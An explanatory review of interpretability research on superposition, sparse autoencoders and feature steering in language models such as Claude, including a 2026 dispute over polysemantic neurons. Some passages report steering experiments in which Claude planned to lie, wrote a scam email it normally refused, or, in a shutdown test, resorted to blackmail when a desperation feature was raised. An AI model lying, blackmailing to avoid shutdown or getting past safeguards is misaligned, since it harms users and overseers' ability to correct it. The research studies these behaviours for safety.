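By 2025 the team had methods for extracting features, and Olah used them to restate the old results in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). For any feature X, he defines two related ones: prev(X), meaning that X was present at the previous token, and say(X), which pushes the model to produce X. The three kinds of head then take one line each:

- A copying head turns X into say(X).
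- A previous-token head turns X into prev(X).
- An induction head attends from X to positions marked prev(X), and turns the feature Y that it finds there into say(Y).

The note also explains why the 2021 eigenvalue tests worked. In a small model, the embeddings act roughly as simple features, one per token, and the unembeddings as the matching say(X) features. A copying head should therefore link each token mainly to itself. The table of these links then has its large positive numbers along the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are positive.

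The change matters most for larger models, where tokens poorly describe what the network represents. X can now be any property, so a head that translates could work like one that copies, with X as a meaning instead of a word. The note does not test this or report any new experiments, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the collection like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

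## The superposition hypothesis of 2022 and the dispute over it in 2026

Anthropic's bet on interpretability rests on the claim that a neural network divides into parts people can understand, and polysemantic neurons cast doubt on that claim. Neurons are the natural parts of an MLP layer because the activation function acts on each one separately, unlike other directions in the layer's activations. But a polysemantic neuron has several meanings, and its activation doesn't show which of them the network has detected.

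Researchers who cannot split an activation into parts have to understand it whole, which quickly becomes impossible. If a layer holds 100 features, each either on or off, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, which is more than 10³⁰. A researcher with a list of the features has only 100 things to learn.

In June 2022, Anthropic published research on language models designed to have fewer polysemantic neurons. In September, it published a study of the suspected cause of such neurons, using tiny networks.

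### A change to the neurons, and its side effect

A neuron's activation function is the rule that turns its total into an output, such as the cut-off at zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual rule with one that makes the neurons of a layer compete. The new rule (SoLU for short) applies softmax to all the totals in the layer, then multiplies each total by its softmax weight:

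$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

With four neurons, the totals [4, 0, 0, 0] become about [3.8, 0, 0, 0], while [1, 1, 1, 1] become [0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25]. A concept with its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over many neurons shrinks. The team hoped this would push training towards one concept per neuron.

On its own, the rule made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The team fixed this by adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. Models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary ones within 5 per cent of their size.

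Three authors, including Dario Amodei, judged how interpretable the neurons were. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model in random order, without knowing which model each neuron came from.

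| Model | Interpretable neurons, ordinary version | Interpretable neurons, SoLU version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

In the largest model the gain was about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The team did not know why the effect had shrunk, but suggested that neurons in large models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

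Still, the team could now interpret neurons in the first MLP layer, where it had previously made almost no progress. Three early neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. A neuron in the middle of one model responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. Late neurons helped spell out words, for example by making "rag" more likely after "st" in "stragglers".

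The side effect came from the layer normalisation. It enlarges activations that are small overall, so it can restore concepts that the new rule had shrunk. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the rescaling, its weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the team thought the difference was too large to be bias. Anyone who looked only at the activations before the rescaling could have wrongly concluded that they understood the whole layer.

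The team took this as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because performance dropped when the rule suppressed concepts spread over several neurons and recovered when those concepts could get through again. It later cautioned that a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires strongly may still have several when it fires weakly, so the ratings in its test were a poor guide to whether a neuron had a single meaning. The same problem came up again in 2026.

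### Five features in two dimensions

In a real language model nobody knows what the features are, so nobody can check whether the model has packed them together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore made up the features themselves. Their input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recover it:

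$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

W is a table of weights that gives each feature a direction in the small space. Multiplying by W squeezes the list, and multiplying by Wᵀ (the same table turned on its side) reads each feature back out along its own direction. The list b holds an offset for each feature, and ReLU is the familiar cut-off at zero. Training reduces the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \, (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

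which adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features. Each feature's errors count in proportion to its importance, Iᵢ.

The team trained such a network on five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always on, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When they were on less often, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were rarely on, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

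In the pentagon, five features, A to E, are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, with directions of length 1 and no offsets. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features two places apart. When only A is on, at full strength, the network's output before ReLU is [1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31]. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving [1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31]. The two 0.31s are interference, false signals for B and E, which are off.

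| Features on | Output for A, B, C, D, E | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0.19 |
| A and B | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 1.69 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |

A network that kept only A and B would have an error of 0 when one of them came on alone and 1 when C, D or E did, which averages 0.6. The pentagon's error of 0.19 is much lower because the cut-off removes the two large negative numbers. Without the cut-off, the pentagon's error would be 1.5, so a purely linear network does better to drop three features.

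The pentagon fails badly when A and C are on together, because its strongest output is then for B, which is absent. Sparsity makes this rare. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, as in one of the team's experiments, only about one in ten of the inputs with any feature on has more than one. If features are nearly always on, they interfere almost constantly, and dropping a feature adds little error because its offset can predict its average value.

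Trained networks reduce interference further with slightly negative offsets and longer directions. In the pentagon, a squared length of 1.45 and an offset of −0.45 would return A at full strength exactly, with zeros for the other four features. But any feature weaker than about 0.31 would vanish from the output.

### Why the switch is sudden

Elhage and colleagues also studied the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. The network can use the dimension for one feature, or for both by pointing them in opposite directions, with weights of 1 and −1. Sharing fails only when both features are on at once.

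A short calculation, again without offsets, shows what follows. Let p be the probability that a feature is on, and suppose that the main feature has importance 1 and the extra one a lower importance I. The average losses are:

- Dropping the extra feature: I × p / 3
- Sharing the dimension: (1 + I) × p² / 6

Dropping a feature adds loss whenever that feature is on, so the loss is proportional to p, the probability that a feature is on. Making two features share a dimension adds loss only when both are on, so that loss is proportional to p² and shrinks much faster as p falls. The two losses are equal at p = 2I / (1 + I), where I is the extra feature's importance relative to the main one. For an extra feature a tenth as important as the main one, this is about 0.18. Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping the extra feature only when p is below this value.

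The best arrangement therefore jumps from one to the other without blending the two. The team called this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing, and found a matching jump in networks it had trained. The result gave the team some hope, because if superposition disappears completely beyond some threshold, researchers may be able to eliminate it rather than just reduce it.

### From toy networks to real ones

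In another experiment, the networks had to compute the absolute value of 100 features with only 40 neurons. They did this approximately, by computing with overlapping features as well as storing them. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron seems to respond to a single feature to someone who checks only its strongest activations. Researchers had already noticed this pattern in language models.

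*Toy Models of Superposition* lists other ways its toy models resemble real networks, such as having both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. But the team doubted that the neat geometry would carry over to real networks, and its experiments showed only that superposition can happen, not that it explains any particular neuron in a real model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition the "widely accepted" explanation of polysemantic neurons, but it also mentions work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that such neurons can arise by accident from noise or from the way a network is trained.

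Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition because of safety. To rule out a kind of behaviour, they wanted to be able to go through every feature in a model. They didn't expect a capable model to lack a feature for deception, since a model that understands the world will represent unpleasant things. They hoped instead to show that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. They saw three ways to get a complete list of features:

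1. Build models without superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on large activations is enough, but the network then performs worse. In a real model the cost could be high, because language models know about people who come up less than once in a million tokens, and features that rare can share neurons at little cost. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of their neurons for each input, might soften the trade-off by making extra neurons cheap.
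2. Leave the model alone and find its features afterwards. Researchers would look for a list of directions, longer than the list of neurons, that lets them write every activation as a sum of a few directions. This does not harm the model, but the search is hard in a large one.
3. Do some of both, by training a model to have a little less superposition and then decoding the rest.

Anthropic's team next chose to search for features in finished models, using sparse autoencoders.

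### Cammarata's rereading

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the people who had proposed superposition, withdrew his support for it. He had studied InceptionV1 with Olah and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers misread the original evidence. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

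He first revisits the 2020 example of a car signal spread over dog neurons in InceptionV1. He now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network was not storing the car signal there for later use. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

He also argues that neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, detects V shapes. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is better evidence than a new label alone, because an explanation that covers what the neuron ignores is easier to prove wrong. It is less clear how a V shape explains the furry legs in the images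 that the 2020 team optimised for this neuron. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), a report from the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

Cammarata's main result concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with newer architectural features, designed to help deep networks learn, and kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer of the new version are easily interpretable. This alone does not show that the original had no superposition, because the changes might have removed it. Anthropic had already found in 2022 that a change of architecture can make neurons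 easier to interpret.

Two further findings count more directly against superposition. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that they would mix unrelated concepts the most because small networks have the least room. He also retrained the original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. These had grown to cover related concepts, a process he calls recursive generalization. In a language model, for example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

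Cammarata counts neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output, in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. He estimates that about 90 per cent have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

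### What counts as one job

The figures from different years look like a dramatic improvement, but they measure different things:

| Model | Who judged, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Anthropic transformers, 2022 | People, in two minutes, looking for one rule behind the strongest activations | about 35% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | OpenAI's automated method, by its most generous measure | 1.7% interpretable |
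| A one-layer Anthropic model, 2023 | A rater, on a scale from 0 to 14 | median neuron scored 0 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Cammarata with AI tools, looking for one main meaning | about 70% of 500 random neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Goodfire's preliminary audits, looking for one main job | about 90% of neuron poles |

GPT-2 XL comes closest to a fair comparison, because both figures are from the same model. But Cammarata had better tools in 2026 and also used a different standard, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent reflects both changes. Nobody has applied the old and new standards to the same neurons. Anthropic's raters found 35 per cent of neurons readable in 2022, far more than the automated method did a year later, which also shows how much the standard matters. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the essay, *I Can See Everything* (2026), likewise concludes that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent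 does not compare like with like.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on what one counts as a single thing and on how far one looks into weak activations. In the small sets he has examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when he considers only strong activations. He argues that weak activations mostly add related meanings, as when a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages.

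Checking strong activations cannot decide between the two accounts, because the toy networks of 2022 also predict neurons with one clear meaning at high activation and others at low activation. Finding related meanings in one neuron doesn't decide between them either. Cammarata describes superposition as packing unrelated concepts together, but Elhage and colleagues found that when their toy networks could not keep apart features that tend to occur together, the networks placed those features close to each other. The two accounts disagree clearly only about weak activations unrelated to a neuron's main meaning, and nobody has yet counted these blind and with a fixed standard.

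### The replies

Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay than other people in AI. Mowshowitz quotes Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that its publication "may be one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Ball was more careful in his newsletter post *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), allowing that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about the implications. Evžen Wybitul observed that the enthusiasm came largely from OpenAI staff outside the field, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the work was fine.

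Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-authored Anthropic's 2022 paper on SoLU, raised the most substantial objections. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that good explanations of single neurons would give a complete picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together be part of a plan to take over the world.

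Older evidence also comes from InceptionV1. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton found the missed curve detectors and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. The same network can therefore contain clean neurons and features spread over several neurons, and Cammarata would need to explain both.

### What Anthropic would have to revise

If Cammarata is right, superposition was the wrong explanation for why MLP layers blocked Anthropic's progress in 2021. Anthropic's team would not need a second network to untangle the neurons before studying how they connect. It could return to the Clarity team's method of reading neurons and weights directly, with AI agents doing most of the work. Any result that treats sparse autoencoder features as a network's true parts would need checking against the neurons. The claim that networks divide into understandable parts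 would be stronger, because finding those parts would take no special decomposition.

Much of the programme does not depend on how the dispute over superposition is resolved. The 2021 work on attention heads analysed the weights directly and did not involve MLP neurons. The findings about toy networks remain true of those networks. Whether steering with a direction works does not depend on whether each neuron represents a single concept.

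The residual stream would also still have superposition even if every neuron were clean. Far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions, so they cannot all use non-overlapping directions.

Clean neurons alone would not make a model safe to rely on either. The SoLU paper pointed out in 2022 that a model like GPT-3 has millions of neurons, so even labelling each one correctly would not provide an overall understanding. Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. He expects this to work better than searching for a single idea such as "deception", which probably consists of many smaller parts. He calls the larger hope, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative".

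## Dictionary learning on Claude, 2023 and 2024

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports training models so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons could still respond to several unrelated things. The result contradicted the Anthropic team's 2022 expectation that a model built without superposition would be easier to read, though it would perform worse.

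A network with a single on-off neuron shows why training can favour neurons with more than one meaning. Suppose each text contains one of four equally common features, A to D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token correctly but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens for the other features, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, which makes polysemantic neurons weaker evidence for superposition than they had seemed in 2020.

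So the team turned to decoding finished models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the model under study, which stays unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation x into one number per feature in the dictionary, and most of these numbers are zero. Its decoder then adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

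$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature i, $W_i$ and $b_i$ are its encoder weights and offset, $d_i$ is its direction, and $b^{dec}$ is an offset shared by all features. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

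The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is also multiplied by the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce it by making every $f_i$ tiny and every direction very long.

In a made-up example, the activation is [1.2, 1.6] and the dictionary has three features. Every encoder offset is −1.2 and the decoder offset is zero.

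| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | [0.6, 0.8] | [0.9, 1.2] | 3.00 − 1.2 = 1.80 | 1.8 |
| DNA sequences | [0.96, −0.28] | [1.44, −0.42] | 1.06 − 1.2 = −0.14 | 0 |
| Hebrew script | [−0.8, 0.6] | [−1.2, 0.9] | 0 − 1.2 = −1.20 | 0 |

The DNA direction overlaps with the Arabic one, so it picks up a false signal of 1.06, which the offset and cut-off remove. The decoder then returns 1.8 × [0.6, 0.8] = [1.08, 1.44], close to the original.

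The dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers, so it could write the same activation in many other ways. With λ at 0.4, the loss ranks them:

| Description of [1.2, 1.6] | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic at 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Arabic at 2.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DNA at 5.7 and Hebrew at 5.3 | 0 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| No features | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

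Without the penalty, "a great deal of DNA and Hebrew" would be as good a description as "Arabic". The penalty favors the short description, on the assumption that the model's own features are rarely active. It also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how active features are, which is called shrinkage. For example, Arabic at 1.8 scores better than the exact answer, 2.0, because the penalty is smaller for a slightly weaker feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they believed shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders.

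Researchers have three main settings to choose:

- A higher λ gives fewer active features per token, but worse reconstruction and more shrinkage. In the example, the cheapest description is an empty one once λ reaches 4.
- A larger dictionary can hold rarer and more specific features, but costs more to train and may contain more features that never fire.
- More training data gives sharper features. Computing cost grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so a fixed budget has to be split between the two.

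Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the loss is only a stand-in for the goal of finding features that people can understand. Bricken and colleagues looked for a better single measure but found none, so they also inspected features by hand.

Anthropic's researchers chose a sparse autoencoder over stronger dictionary learning methods partly because it scales to billions of examples. Its encoder also works much like an MLP layer, whereas a stronger method might have found features that the model itself cannot access.

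### A one-layer model, October 2023

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of the MLP layer's activations and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. They left 460 of those features out of their analysis because 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

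One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this feature was active. That share was 25 per cent when the feature was barely active and 98 per cent when it was strongly active. The feature missed some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", on which a related feature was active instead. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying neurons alone would have had little chance of noticing the Arabic feature.

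The team chose that feature because it was easy to check. For a broader test, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons without knowing which ranges came from features. The team drew the ranges evenly from weak to strong, whereas its 2022 ratings had looked mostly at strong activations. The median score was 12 for feature ranges and 0 for neuron ranges, and anything above 8 counted as "quite interpretable". The gap is large, but it rests on one person's judgement.

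Claude provided a second evaluation, covering far more features. It wrote an explanation of each feature from example texts, then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the feature would fire on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also had to identify which tokens a feature makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, against 50 per cent for guessing.

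Bricken and colleagues also intervened in the model. Setting the Arabic feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they prompted it with the numbers 1 to 10 and held a feature at its highest observed value, the text it produced matched that feature's meaning. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output, so these results are independent evidence that the model uses the features.

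To test whether the features describe the model or just the training text, the team shuffled the model's weights at random and trained an autoencoder on the result. This autoencoder found many features for single words, but the others made little sense. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for each feature's closest match there. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

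Some findings complicate the idea that a model has one true list of features. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing any data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The team called this feature splitting, and suggested that small dictionaries summarise families of more specific features. If so, researchers don't need to find the "correct" number of features, but any count depends on the size of the dictionary.

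The features also left out part of what the layer does. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79 per cent of the benefit it normally gets from the layer. The largest dictionary, with a lower penalty, kept 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues urged considerable caution about these numbers, because each further gain may need many more features than the last.

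Researchers outside Anthropic were working on the same approach. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham and others, reports features that fire only on apostrophes, with separate ones for apostrophes in words like "don't" and "we'll".

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model can do very little, and a major worry was that dictionary learning would fail on the models people use. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published results from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They applied the method to the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer and partly because they expected to find abstract features there.

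| Dictionary | Features | Never active in 10 million tokens | Still in use (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Medium | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Large | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Nearly two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they never fired.

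Many of the remaining features were far more abstract than those of 2023. One for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another fired on many kinds of coding error, including division by zero and the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same typo in English prose.

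Templeton and colleagues again checked that the features were more than relabelled neurons. They found that 82 per cent of the features they sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. They also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, score how well texts matched the proposed meanings of four features chosen because they were easy to interpret. Texts that activated a feature strongly matched its proposed meaning very well, while those that activated it weakly matched less well.

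The opposite check, whether a feature fires every time its concept appears, proved too hard to do rigorously. This check matters more for a safety monitor, because a deception feature that fires only on deception is of limited use if it misses half the cases.

### How common a concept has to be

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. To see what determines whether a concept gets a feature, the team chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often their names appear in training data.

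In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature if it appeared more often than a certain threshold, which was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. For the largest dictionary, the threshold was slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use.

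A dictionary can capture information without having a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and one for New York State would together identify New York City. But an auditor going through the list of features would have to think of that combination.

This is a concern for safety work, because some of what auditors most want to find could be rare in ordinary text. The team saw some reason for optimism, because many features, such as the one for security vulnerabilities, respond both to discussion of a concept and to examples of it. Training text that discusses a danger might therefore be enough for the dictionary to include a feature that detects it.

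### Safety-relevant features and Golden Gate Claude

The team could not look at each of the millions of features. It mostly searched by giving the model a prompt about a topic and seeing which features fired, then using other prompts to rule out those that fired regardless of topic. It found features for deception, power-seeking, flattery, insecure code and biological weapons, among others.

To test what the features do, the researchers steered with them. They split the activation at each token into the autoencoder's reconstruction and whatever it had failed to capture. In the reconstruction they fixed one feature at a chosen value, left the rest alone, and let the model carry on. They stated the values as multiples of the feature's highest activation in the training data:

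| Feature | Setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Code errors | 3× | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Insecure code | 5× | Wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security hole |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Called a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | 5× | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
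| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write |

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10× its maximum activation made the model describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic released a public version, Golden Gate Claude, which made the idea of a feature easy to grasp. It also brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, a clear example of a side effect of steering.

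The paper also reports subtler side effects. One feature fired on text about gender imbalance in professions, and the team labelled it as awareness of gender bias. When the researchers turned it up and asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model used only feminine pronouns instead of mixing "he" and "she", while explaining that this reflected a stereotype. A developer who trusted the label and turned the feature up to reduce bias would have got a more biased answer. At 20×, a feature for hatred made the model alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it.

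Steering usually had useful effects only at values that the feature never reaches on its own. The team suspected this was because related features normally fire together and steering raised only one. At around 100×, the model tended to break down and repeat a single token. Steering shows that a feature can influence behaviour, but it puts the model in a state that ordinary text would not produce.

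In the paper's most direct test, Claude told a small lie. The researchers asked it to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its input. A feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum, Claude repeated the word and admitted that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

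This example is encouraging, but it does little to support the claim that interpretability finds problems outside tests miss, because the lie was already obvious from the answer.

The team also compared features with simpler methods in a few cases. It built probe directions by subtracting the activations for prompts without a property from those for prompts with it. It could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that most activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. The team built the probes from only the handful of examples it had used to find the feature, although probes normally learn from a large dataset. Outside researchers later ran much tougher comparisons. Regardless of how features compare with probes, a dictionary can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, as it did with the inner-conflict feature.

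### What the dictionaries missed

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Sonnet. The team has since called what its dictionaries miss "dark matter". Some of it might be rare features that a larger dictionary would find. Some may not fit the method, for instance if the model represents certain concepts as curved shapes or surfaces instead of single directions.

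The team estimated that, with the methods of 2024, training dictionaries big enough to find all the features in every layer would take much more computing than training Claude 3 Sonnet had. It called this untenable and said the field needed much more efficient algorithms.

Even a complete dictionary would not explain attention. A model may also spread one feature over several layers, so that an autoencoder at any one layer captures only part of it. Transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations, were one response to these problems.

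The most important limit for safety is that the presence of a feature does not predict behaviour. Elhage and colleagues had argued in 2022 that any capable model is likely to have a feature for deception. When the team asked Claude questions such as "What's going on in your head?", the most active features included one for spirits and ghosts and one for AI escaping human control. A model might use the second feature to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work did not show that any feature was "*actually* useful for safety", only that many plausibly were. They thought the better question was when such features activate, for instance while someone is trying to bypass the model's safeguards.

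### Which features matter

Even on a single prompt, the most active features may not be the ones that most affect the answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which together make a sensible chain of reasoning. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. The team called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

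In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's usual description is also a poor guide to its effect on the model's answers. Researchers normally describe a feature by the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. On the question "What is the color of grass?", two features looked alike by both measures and seemed to mean green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature mostly fed into later features for web colour codes. On a question about green's code, suppressing it changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

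The researchers then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group affecting a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature. It scored 0.446 when it also saw the tokens each feature makes more likely. Adding the later features each candidate connects to improved the score to 0.355, but ten groups is a small sample and the result is still far from reliable.

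The same problem arose with features for desperation. The researchers used a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers increased its activation. That feature was also the only one whose connections suggested a role in acting on desperation rather than talking about it. An auditor who chose a feature by its label could easily have monitored the wrong one.

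Long conversations are hard to analyse with a sparse autoencoder because it produces a separate set of active features for every token. Even a short transcript can yield thousands of active features, many of them about grammar or exact wording. In June 2026, Anthropic described a method from its fellows programme that addresses this, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder. It averages the residual stream over everything one speaker says in a turn and learns to reconstruct that average, so each turn has a single set of features.

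The fellows trained both kinds of autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then evaluated both kinds of feature. It picked the correct turn out of ten 95 per cent of the time using ordinary features and 74 per cent using turn-averaged ones, because ordinary features often reveal particular words. When asked which set described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged features 77 per cent of the time.

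## Outside tests of dictionary features, 2024 and 2025

Researchers have no known set of correct features to compare a dictionary against, but they can test whether it helps with tasks that matter outside interpretability. If dictionary features are close to the concepts a model uses, they should beat simpler tools at detecting those concepts or steering the model with them.

By early 2025 few people had carefully compared dictionary features with other methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) list three successes, each a detailed study of a single example, and only two failures. In one success, switching off features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). In one failure, researchers tried to make a model forget what it knew about bioweapons by fixing features at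 chosen values, and this worked worse than existing methods.

Three larger tests followed within three months. They used openly available models, because outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations.

### Steering and detection with 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. Its 500 concepts came from the labels of dictionary features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. An OpenAI model wrote texts expressing each concept, and the competing methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept.

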